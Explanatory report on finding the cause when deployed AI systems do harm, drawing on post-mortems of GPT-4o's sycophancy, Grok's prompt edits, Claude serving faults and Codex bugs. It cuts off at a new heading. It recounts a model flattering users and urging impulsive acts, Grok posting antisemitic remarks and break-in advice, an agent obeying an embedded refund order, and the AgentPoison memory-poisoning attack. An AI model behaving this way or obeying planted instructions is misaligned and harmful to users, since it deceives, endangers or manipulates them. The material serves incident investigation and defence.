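# Finding the cause when a deployed AI system does harm: model change, user memory, integrator setup or user manipulation

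## The parts of a deployed AI system and what it means to say one of them caused a harm

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and everything companies put around it, including the software that runs the model, standing instructions, saved notes about users, and links to databases and websites. Chatbots, customer-service assistants and agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions on a computer) are all built this way. When such a system does harm, for example by recommending a dangerous dose or deleting a company's records, somebody has to work out which part of the system, or which person's act, produced the behaviour, a task called attribution.

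When a deployed AI system does harm, there are usually four possible explanations. The model itself may have changed. Information the system kept about the user from earlier sessions may have skewed its replies. The integrator, meaning the company or person who built the product on the model, may have given it bad instructions or too much access. Or a user may have deliberately got the system to behave in ways its makers had tried to prevent.

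Engineers repair whatever they think caused the harm, so if they are wrong, the fault remains. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that carry stored material from one task to the next, warns that operators may retrain a model when they should have isolated its memory, or blame a user's instruction when the decisive input came through a tool.

### One request, part by part

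In an invented example, a pharmacy chain runs an AI assistant on its website, and a customer with a bad back asks whether it would be safe to take another painkiller tonight.

The words of the reply come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google controls the weights, and the pharmacy rents access to the model. This arrangement is normal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that almost all of them ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. When the weights are closed, only the developer can examine them. The pharmacy sees only a model name, and the developer can change the weights without changing the name. The model can also be switched further down the supply chain. Nine of the 30 agents let business customers choose among several developers'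 models, and HubSpot's Breeze, a tool companies use to build their own agents, selects the model automatically.

Serving software loads the weights onto chips, distributes requests among machines and applies settings such as how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Whoever hosts the model, either the developer or a cloud company, controls this layer and can inspect it. A bad setting or a faulty machine changes the replies without changing the weights, and people outside see only the replies. In the broad sense this is also a model change, because the same input now produces different behaviour.

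The pharmacy writes the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. For example, the prompt might tell the model to answer questions about the pharmacy's products and send questions about doses to a pharmacist. Customers normally cannot read it, and an employee can rewrite it in an afternoon without creating a new version number that outsiders might notice. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an edit at xAI in May 2025 that made its chatbot Grok raise a political topic in unrelated conversations. The scaffolding is the code that joins instructions, messages and tool results into one text for the model and passes the model's output to the tools. The integrator usually controls the scaffolding as well, or buys it from a supplier.

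Memory is another part of the system. The customer mentioned in March that a doctor had raised the dose, and the system saved a note. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists memory storage and memory retrieval as separate components. This distinction is useful because an accurate note can do harm if the software retrieves it at the wrong moment. Control over memory is split between the company that builds the mechanism, the customer whose conversations supply the content, and the software that picks which notes to retrieve. Some products show users their saved notes, but the list doesn't show which notes were used in a particular reply. Memory also changes through ordinary use, without anyone deciding to change it.

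The assistant may next look up the customer's past orders. The integrator gives it permission to do this, but another company may run the database, and either company can change its part of the system without warning the other. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a support agent that normally checks a customer's order history but sometimes reaches its lookup limit. It then gives generic advice instead, and to the customer the model seems to have become worse.

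The customer controls the message and the earlier turns that led up to it, and the integrator can inspect them afterwards if it kept a log. A small change in wording may change the reply. The last part is third-party content, here perhaps a web page the assistant fetches about the painkiller. Whoever runs the page can change it at any time, and neither the pharmacy nor the developer will know unless one of them saved a copy.

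All of this text, from system prompt to web page, makes up the context, which is what the model receives before it answers. Hardly anyone can see both the context and the machinery that processes it. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a platform like HubSpot's as a joint product of the platform and the business that configures it, in which neither fully controls or sees the other's contribution. CoSAI similarly makes model developers and hosts responsible for the model's robustness and the serving infrastructure, and application builders responsible for prompts, context, filtering and incident detection. (European law distinguishes "provider" from "deployer", but that division does not match this one.) Dividing the duties does not let the pharmacy see the servers or the developer see the pharmacy's refill database.

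### What each explanation predicts

An investigator who can't inspect every part can still ask who encountered the harm, when it began and what makes it stop. The comparison of possible causes should also include serving faults and prompt injection (instructions that someone other than the user or integrator hides in material the system reads), because people often mistake them for one of the four main causes.

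| Explanation | Where the harm appears | What should make it stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model change | Among many users, often in several products, from one date | Going back to the earlier model |
| Memory | In one account, across separate conversations | Turning memory off |
| Integrator setup | Within one product, while others on the same model behave normally | Undoing the change to prompt, tools or permissions |
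| User manipulation | Only after conversations with certain steering messages | Making the plain request without the steering |
| Serving fault | In scattered requests that pass through the faulty machines or settings | Sending the same input through healthy ones |
| Prompt injection | Wherever a session pulls in the planted text | Removing that text |

These predictions are for tidy conditions, which are rare in real systems. Companies release changes to a fraction of users at a time, so the effects of one change can appear over several weeks instead of on a single date. Changes also overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate product changes, made on different schedules, that together looked like one broad decline, though direct access to the model was unaffected. If a product misbehaves and the model alone does not, the cause is more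 likely to be on the integrator's side, even when the integrator and the developer are the same company.

Harm caused by memory follows an account only if each account has its own store, and some agents share one. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like misalignment of the model, meaning a fault in the goals it got from training. CoSAI describes an attack called AgentPoison, in which the attacker plants malicious examples in an agent's memory or knowledge base and a short trigger phrase in a later request retrieves them. On three agents, the trigger retrieved the planted records at least 82% of the time, and the full attack succeeded at least 63% of the time. An investigator who looked only at the conversations would see that harm followed certain phrases and would probably conclude that the cause was user manipulation.

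The term "prompt injection" adds to the confusion. CoSAI uses it for crafted input of any sort, and uses "indirect prompt injection" for material planted in outside sources. An investigator who wants to know whether the user caused the harm needs the narrower meaning, in which the hidden instructions come from a third party. Finding such instructions does not prove that they caused the harm. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark of annotated agent runs, includes a run where a tool result contained an injected instruction but the agent carried on with the user's original task. The annotation treats the user's request as the cause and the injection as a distractor. In another run, the main cause of a disclosure was a standing instruction in memory, and the tool operations in between only carried it out.

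### Counterfactual, contributing and root causes

A working paper from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives a workable definition of a cause: any act, omission, condition or circumstance whose removal would have prevented the accident or reduced the injury and damage. This definition is counterfactual, meaning that it compares what happened with what would have happened without the suspected factor.

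With a language model, one such comparison is not enough. The same prompt may produce a harmful reply today and a harmless one tomorrow, as Microsoft points out in its advice to incident responders, so the comparison has to be between rates over many runs. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, write the effect of a suspected hazard H on a harm h as

Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

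the probability of harm when the experimenter puts the hazard in, minus the probability when the experimenter takes it out. The "do" matters. People who keep memory switched on may be heavier users with more personal questions, and simply comparing their harmful replies with everyone else's would mix the effect of memory with the effect of being that sort of user. Setting the factor by hand, in two copies of the situation that are otherwise the same, removes the confusion. The copy without the suspected cause is the matched control.

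A positive difference means that the factor raises the rate of harm, but it does not show whether a particular customer would have received the bad reply anyway. The test can also miss real causes. Suppose a line in the pharmacy's system prompt requires a definite figure in every answer, a note in memory wrongly records that the customer is a nurse who wants plain doses, and either is enough to produce the dangerous reply. Removing only the line or only the note leaves the harm in place, so neither appears to be a cause. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) analyses the same problem in the study of disease, where a true cause can appear to have no effect because another sufficient set of causes was also present. To find such causes, investigators have to remove factors together as well as singly, which soon requires many runs.

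A contributing cause meets a looser standard. Annex 13, ICAO's rules for accident investigation, defines "contributing factors" to include anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Because chance affects almost every reply a model gives, most of the causes found in an AI investigation will be of this kind. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, proposes dropping the word "cause" from accident reports altogether in its position paper *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023). It argues that the press reads only the paragraph under that heading and takes it as blame. This argument has some merit for AI companies too, but an engineer can't tell what to work on first from a list of contributing factors that doesn't show how much each one mattered.

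NASA uses the term "root cause" for the events, conditions or organisational factors that created the direct cause, and warns that fixing only the direct cause leaves the root causes able to produce new failures. In the pharmacy, the direct cause might be a dosage note that is six months out of date. Deleting the note protects one customer, but the root cause might be that the memory feature never expires medical information, or that nobody had the job of testing it before launch.

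The step nearest the harm is often the least informative. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a message with an embedded order to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the purchase, decides to refund it, issues the money and writes a confirmation. The refund command moved the money, but it followed mechanically from the decision one step earlier, which came after the embedded order. To find out which step mattered, an investigator has to change a step and see whether the outcome changes.

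Responsibility is a separate matter from causation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes a component that only passed bad data along from one that had both the information needed to reject it and the duty to do so. Experiments cannot establish that duty, which someone must have assigned beforehand. According to the same work, a counterfactual test can challenge an attribution but does not prove it.

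### Capabilities gained and capabilities brought out

Suppose the pharmacy adopts a new model and connects it to the ordering system, and shortly afterward the assistant starts placing refill orders that no customer requested. The new model may be able to combine the necessary steps in a way the old one couldn't, or the old model may have been equally capable but lacked the connection.

Running the old model in the new setup helps show whether the new model gained a capability or the setup brought out one that the old model already had. If the old model also places the orders, it already had the capability. If it fails where the new model succeeds, that is some evidence of a gain, but the old model might have succeeded with a better prompt or more attempts. Even repeated failures can't fully rule out that it had the capability.

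The difference matters for the repair. Going back to the old model does not remove a capability that the old model also has, and any other integrator who makes the same connection may bring it out again. Tests of the model alone can easily miss it. Staufer and colleagues stress that safety-critical behaviour comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model's own abilities. Yet they found safety documents specific to the agent, rather than the underlying model, for only four of the 30 agents they studied.

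### When two causes work together

In the examples so far, each cause has had its own effect, but a cause's effect often depends on which other causes are present. Suppose the pharmacy introduced its memory feature and its new model in the same month, and dangerous advice then became much more frequent. Suppose testers then measured the share of harmful replies with the old and new models, each with and without memory. The figures are invented.

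| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 2% |
| New model | 3% | 20% |

Between the old arrangement and the new one the rate rose by 19 percentage points. How much of that belongs to the model?

How much of the increase is credited to each change depends on which change is made first. With memory off, switching from the old model to the new one raises the rate from 1% to 3%, so the model is credited with 2 percentage points. Turning memory on then raises the rate from 3% to 20%, so memory is credited with 17. If memory is turned on first, it raises the rate from 1% to 2% and is credited with 1 point. The new model then raises the rate from 2% to 20% and is credited with 18. Both calculations use the same measurements, so a developer could truthfully say that its model added 2 points, and the team behind the memory feature could truthfully say that memory added 1.

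This happens because the two changes interact. If their effects had only added up, the rate with both would have been 4%, which is the original 1% plus 2 points for the model and 1 point for memory. The other 16 points appear only when both changes are present.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, averages over the possible orders. For two factors there are only two orders:

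- Model: (2 + 18) / 2 = 10 points
- Memory: (17 + 1) / 2 = 9 points

The shares add up to the full 19, and neither side gains by choosing a convenient starting point. The rule gives each factor the points it adds alone, plus half of the joint 16. The even split comes from the rule, which is a reasonable convention for splitting a bill, but the measurements don't show that the model caused half of the joint points. The shares can also shift if someone adds a third factor, such as the wording of the system prompt. So "the model caused 10 of the 19 points" reflects an accounting method, and it doesn't mean that repairing the model can remove only 10.

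In 1,000 conversations with the new model and memory on, 200 replies are harmful. Going back to the old model leaves 20, a cut of 90%. Keeping the new model and turning memory off leaves 30, a cut of 85%. The two cuts add up to 175% because most of the harmful replies needed both the new model and memory, so either repair prevents them. At least 150 of the 200 needed both, assuming that neither the new model nor memory ever prevents a harmful reply that would otherwise have occurred.

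Epidemiologists also face this problem. *Educational note*, an article on types of causes, describes Kenneth Rothman's 1976 model, in which a disease occurs only when several component causes act together. A component's attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not occur without it. Since one case can depend on several components, their separate fractions need not sum to their combined fraction. The sums can differ even when the causes don't interact. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures that never occur in the same person. Their separate fractions are 16.7% and 37.5%, which sum to 54.2%, but their combined fraction is 44.5%.

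For the pharmacy, then, the four measured rates and the time and side effects of each repair matter more than the ranking of causes. Turning memory off might take minutes and leave the harm rate at 3%. Restoring the old model would lower the rate to 2% but bring back any faults the new model had fixed. Doing both would return it to 1%. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents in live use that takes a similar approach. Where feasible, the system reruns a failure while varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently. When it cannot isolate one cause, it keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown", because blaming the model anyway could lead to training it to work around a broken tool.

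## Companies' own reports after a product misbehaved

After a serious failure, software companies often publish a post-mortem, an account of what broke, when, and how engineers repaired it. AI developers now do the same. Because outsiders see so little of a deployed system, these reports contain much of the public evidence about why such systems misbehave. They resemble medical case reports, in which a doctor describes one patient in detail, usually with no untreated patient for comparison. Unlike the doctor, though, the company may have caused the problem it is reporting.

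### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users quickly complained that the chatbot had begun to flatter them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or of their interests.

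Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the model's sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. That week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback from users.

OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May described several changes that may have contributed. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

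That is an interaction, like the one between the pharmacy's new model and its new memory feature. OpenAI presented this explanation as a belief. To test it, the company would have to train versions of the model with one change left out at a time and count the sycophantic replies from each, and it reported no such runs.

The update mostly did well in tests before release. These included offline evaluations, where testers run a model on fixed sets of questions, and A/B tests, where a small number of users get the new model and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the trial users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. Because the A/B test was a controlled experiment, OpenAI could have measured how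 much the update increased sycophancy by scoring both groups' replies afterwards, if it kept them. The post gives no such figures.

It is also hard to infer the cause from the repair. The prompt patch and the rollback came about a day apart, so outsiders can't tell how much each one helped. And a remedy may work without addressing the cause. The new instructions, for example, reduced a tendency that OpenAI says came from training.

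OpenAI wrote that memory, meaning stored information about a user, had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. It did not say whether it had looked for one. Finding out whether memory broadly increases sycophancy takes experiments with memory switched on and off.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

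### Grok's instructions and Grok's users

xAI's Grok answers questions in public on the social network X, so its failures are easy to see. In February 2025 users found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and that xAI removed the line.

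On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including some about the New York Knicks basketball team. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The company promised to publish the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop employees from editing them without review.

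The pattern fits that explanation. The fault appeared in one product on one date, concerned one subject, and stopped after xAI intervened. But xAI didn't disclose the wording of the edit or who made it, and Gizmodo called it "a real mystery who tinkered with Grok." The public could tell that the cause was probably on the integrator's side, but not whether someone had acted without permission or the approval process was sloppy.

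The July episode was harder to explain. On 6 July xAI published a rewritten prompt with a new line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later Grok posted antisemitic remarks, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave users advice on breaking into the home of a Minnesota lawyer (Saeedy, *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, The Wall Street Journal, 2025). xAI shut off the replies that evening and deleted the new line that night. On 9 July Musk attributed the behaviour partly to users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate.

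Late on 11 July the Grok team gave a different account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces at length. The team said that an update to code outside the model had brought deprecated instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and that the update stayed live for 16 hours. To find the harmful wording, the team ran ablations, experiments that remove one element at a time to see what changes. It blamed three lines, which instructed Grok to speak bluntly and not fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new system prompt.

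The Verge Today pointed out that none of the three was the line from 6 July. Anyone following the GitHub log would have found a suspicious edit made at about the right time and stopped looking, but xAI blamed text that had entered by another route. A partial change log can mislead in this way because people blame the change they can see.

Musk's remark and the team's account are partly compatible. According to xAI's analysis, the instruction to match a post's tone made Grok repeat and reinforce hateful material that users had already put in the thread, so the harm in those exchanges depended on both the instruction and the users. Users also deliberately asked for the break-in advice. But Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references came without any such prompting, so manipulation cannot be the whole explanation. Only xAI could remove the instruction, and any system deployed on X had to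 be able to handle hostile posts.

The ablations are better evidence than a company usually offers, since they compare the system with and without a suspected line. xAI published the lines it blamed but not how often the behaviour occurred before and after their removal, so readers can't tell whether it stopped or only became rarer. PolitiFact's Czopek (2025) concluded in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training and the material it gathers had probably contributed as well. Ablating only the instructions cannot rule that out, because a differently trained model might have refused even with the same three lines.

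### Serving faults that looked like a worse model

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers, and some accused the company of quietly lowering quality to save computing power. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the software serving the models, whose weights had not changed.

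The earliest problem began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing system started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic among machines made the misrouting much worse, and at the peak on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.

On 25 August a bad setting on servers using Google's TPU chips began to corrupt output, putting Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and errors in code. The remaining fault was in the step that chooses each next token (a word or piece of a word). The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software samples from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find them. Because some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, they could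 rank different tokens highest, and sometimes the best token was dropped from the list. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding a deeper bug in the approximate method. Engineers removed the workaround in late August, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

Users' reports conflicted because different people were getting different service. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect that many people. At a rate of 0.8%, a person sending 50 independently routed requests would have about a one in three chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. In practice the requests were not independent, because routing was "sticky" and later messages tended to follow the first one to the same server. One person could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague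 noticed nothing. The token-selection bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it, and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

Diagnosis was slow for several reasons. Anthropic's standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. To protect users' privacy, engineers were not allowed to read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they could not see the failing examples there. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

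Anthropic's public explanation grew as the investigation went on. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) noted that the company had earlier reported a 56.5-hour problem in its Opus models. In its running incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic described two more bugs on 9 September and said that one had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the affected models. The figures of 16% and 30% appeared only in the final report of 17 September. "A small percentage" was a fair description for most of August, but it understated the problem for Claude Code users by the end of the month.

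Anthropic corrected the routing, returned to earlier software and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It also began running quality tests continuously on the live service. Engineers could not reproduce the token-selection bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The evidence that this bug affected Sonnet 4 is therefore weaker than the evidence for Haiku 3.5, where they confirmed it.

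### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later Anthropic published another post-mortem, this time about its work as an integrator. Users had complained about Claude Code for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), and the causes were in the product built around the model.

| Change | In effect (2026) | What users noticed | Evidence linking it to the complaints |
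|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers | Complaints soon after release; slightly lower scores in internal tests |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools | A fault found in the code after more than a week's search |
| Instruction limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | A 3% drop in one evaluation |

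The deletion bug shows how misleading symptoms can be. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to its reasons for earlier edits. To make it cheaper to resume old sessions, engineers wrote code to clear that reasoning once after an hour without activity, but the code cleared it again at every later turn. To a user this would look like a weaker model or a broken memory feature. Staff had trouble reproducing the bug because of two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed it in most sessions.

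Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks without seeing a decline. During the investigation, its engineers ran an ablation, removing lines from the prompt and using a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop. Running more evaluations makes a bad result by chance more likely, and Anthropic gave no margin of error. But the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

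Before this report, Anthropic had announced the lower reasoning setting in a notice inside the product. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, was answering complaints online by pointing to this deliberate reduction. His explanation was correct but covered only one of the three changes in the final report.

### How much outsiders could check

Outsiders could check very little of the GPT-4o account, because OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT and did not publish the share of sycophantic replies before, during or after the update. The prompt patch was an exception. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalled writing about it before OpenAI explained its purpose.

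Because Grok's system prompts were published, reporters at The New York Times could test how they affected its answers. They put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, which gives programmers direct access to the model, and attached the prompts xAI had used at different dates. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, Grok refused to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but blamed the left when given the July prompt. By 11 July, the prompts had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

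This is good evidence that xAI's instructions changed Grok's political slant. It does not test xAI's explanation of the posts praising Hitler, because the reporters used the published prompts in their reconstruction, and xAI blamed other text combined with hostile threads on X. The Decoder linked those posts to the instruction to be politically incorrect. On 15 July xAI brought back a prompt that permitted politically incorrect answers, which suggests that the company did not consider that line the main cause. But it had also rebuilt the surrounding code by then, so even a week without similar posts would not have ruled out the line as a cause.

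During the Claude faults of 2025, customers could have compared Sonnet 4's answers across providers, because Amazon's and Google's cloud services also sold the model. The routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at Amazon and less than 0.0004% of requests at Google, against 16% overall. Sending the same questions through Anthropic's own service and one of the cloud services might have pointed to the servers rather than the weights. These figures come from Anthropic's internal records, and outsiders cannot verify them.

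On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint about Claude Code with an analysis of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, according to Vibe Code HQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). A user's logs on that scale can date a decline well, but they can't show what happened on Anthropic's side, and one user's projects may get harder over time. Laurenzo blamed updates in February, but the earliest change in Anthropic's post-mortem dates from 4 March. Anthropic had put a new model, Opus 4.6, into Claude Code in February, so the model is one candidate for the earlier decline, though the post-mortem does not resolve this.

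### Before-and-after evidence without a control group

A dated list of changes is probably the most useful thing a company can publish, because it helps rule out causes. A change made on 16 April cannot have caused complaints in March. If the trouble also stops when engineers reverse a change, that change is more likely to be the cause, but the reversal may not be the only thing that happened in those days. Complaints rise with press coverage, users learn to work around a fault, and engineers rarely make only one repair at a time.

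OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) goes further than most reports, perhaps because the subject was harmless. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. Investigators later found the word concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, a system prompt asking for playful language. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

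The prompt could not be the whole cause, because a third of the goblin mentions appeared outside the Nerdy setting, so the team went on to examine training. It compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words and found that a reward signal designed for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the data sets. It then tracked how often the words appeared during training. The rate rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, so the reward had taught the model a habit that spread beyond the prompt.

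OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and the next model, GPT-5.5, never had it. But mentions of goblins increased again, because GPT-5.5's training had started before the team found the cause. So removing the setting where a behaviour is most common may leave the cause in place. The report does not include a model trained the same way but without the faulty reward. OpenAI had removed the reward from later training by then, but did not yet have a result.

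### Causes a company did not look for

In autumn 2025 users complained that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was getting worse. A dedicated team spent a week on the problem, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported on 31 October that the team had found no single large cause. The report gives unusual detail on hypotheses that failed. The team tested each kind of hardware, every version of the program from 0.40 onwards and two months of prompt changes. They also compared the exact input the model received across several months and found two extra line breaks, which they judged harmless.

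They did find smaller faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. When a conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and repeated summaries reduced accuracy. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in the token-selection software made some answers switch language mid-sentence.

On 8 January 2026, an outside programmer, johnzfitch, reported another fault in Codex. Releases from 1 October 2025 contained a security measure that deleted certain settings before the main program started, including settings that other programs use to find their libraries. On some computers, the programs that Codex launched then fell back on slow substitutes without any error message. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, describes a benchmark in which a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI merged a fix on 9 January and thanked johnzfitch in the release notes.

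The first affected version was 0.43.0, well within the range that OpenAI had tested. The tests presumably showed no decline because they ran on machines without the vulnerable arrangement of libraries. This fault can't explain the earliest complaints, which began around 15 September, before the fault existed. But it does show that a negative finding in a post-mortem rules out only the causes the team tested, under the conditions in which it tested them. The person who found the fault needed access to the program's code and an affected kind of computer, and no outsider could have traced Anthropic's routing error that way.

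### Causes a company may prefer not to name

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously. Four of them recalled that people in the A/B test of the April version of GPT-4o, which employees called HH, had preferred its replies and had been more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, a measure that had become important to the product team. OpenAI's own report lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but it does not mention that HH did well on daily return.

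The omission matters when deciding how to fix the problem. If the fault was a badly weighted reward signal, engineers can adjust the weights. But if the company also chose among finished versions using a metric that flattery may raise, it could still favor flattering versions even after improving the reward signal.

The two accounts also differ about the warnings. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and three employees described an internal channel the team had created to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's report makes the warning seem much vaguer, but it acknowledges long-running discussions of the risk, so the disagreement may be over what counts as flagging it.

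OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March that employees called GG and the company described as more balanced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG would therefore understate the sycophancy, since GG already had some, and the rollback removed only what HH had added.

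## Tests of whether the model itself changed

OpenAI could compare HH with GG because it had the weights of both. An integrator such as the pharmacy chain usually has access only to a model name, the service now running under that name, and any answers it saved before the trouble began. Regulators and outside researchers are in a similar position. All three can still look for a model change by comparing outputs, either from two versions of a model or from one service on two dates.

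### Version names and fixed test sets

Developers often offer a model under two kinds of name. An alias, such as one ending in "latest", points to whichever version the developer currently recommends. A snapshot name, which often includes a date, should always point to the same version. If harm begins while an integrator is using a snapshot name, known as pinning the version, a model update is a less likely cause.

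However, outsiders have to take the developer's word for this. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked the public documentation of nine AI developers. All nine offered versioned model names, and five documented names that customers could pin. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the developer's published safety evaluation. None of the seven developers that also ran chatbots disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using. Verification is technically feasible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents, so a customer who records the hash can check later whether the deployment has changed.

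The system behind a model alias can change substantially while the name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's alias gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 with 14 scripted situations involving delusions, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, each continued for 20 turns. It compared the results with August results for the same alias from the benchmark Spiral-Bench. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion scored about ten times as high as helpful behaviour such as suggesting outside help. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Scores for a GPT-4o alias hardly moved between the two dates, so a difference in how the two teams ran the test is an unlikely explanation. Something behind the GPT-5 alias changed, but the test can't show whether it was the weights, hidden instructions or the serving software.

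The same work gives a reason to test the actual product, where possible, rather than the API version. GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was nearly twice as high through the API as in ChatGPT, even though OpenAI offers that API version for evaluating the chatbot's behaviour. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the score was higher in ChatGPT.

The pharmacy can prepare for an incident by keeping a fixed set of questions and running them before and after every update. *RADE* (2026), a framework for operating language-model systems, defines drift as the share of requests that lead to a different type of outcome in the new version:

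D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request and g is the outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the customer to a human or placing an order. If 40 of 500 saved questions have a different outcome after an update, D is 8%, and an employee can read those 40. If a reply changes from recommending a safe dose to recommending a dangerous one, D does not change, because both are answers. *RADE* therefore pairs D with a check on whether the answers are correct, and adds new questions to the saved ones.

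*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block a new version until it meets the integrator's safety and performance standards. A gate can block an update only if the integrator controls when the update arrives. If the integrator calls the model through an alias, the provider can switch the version behind it, and the integrator may learn of the update from its customers.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

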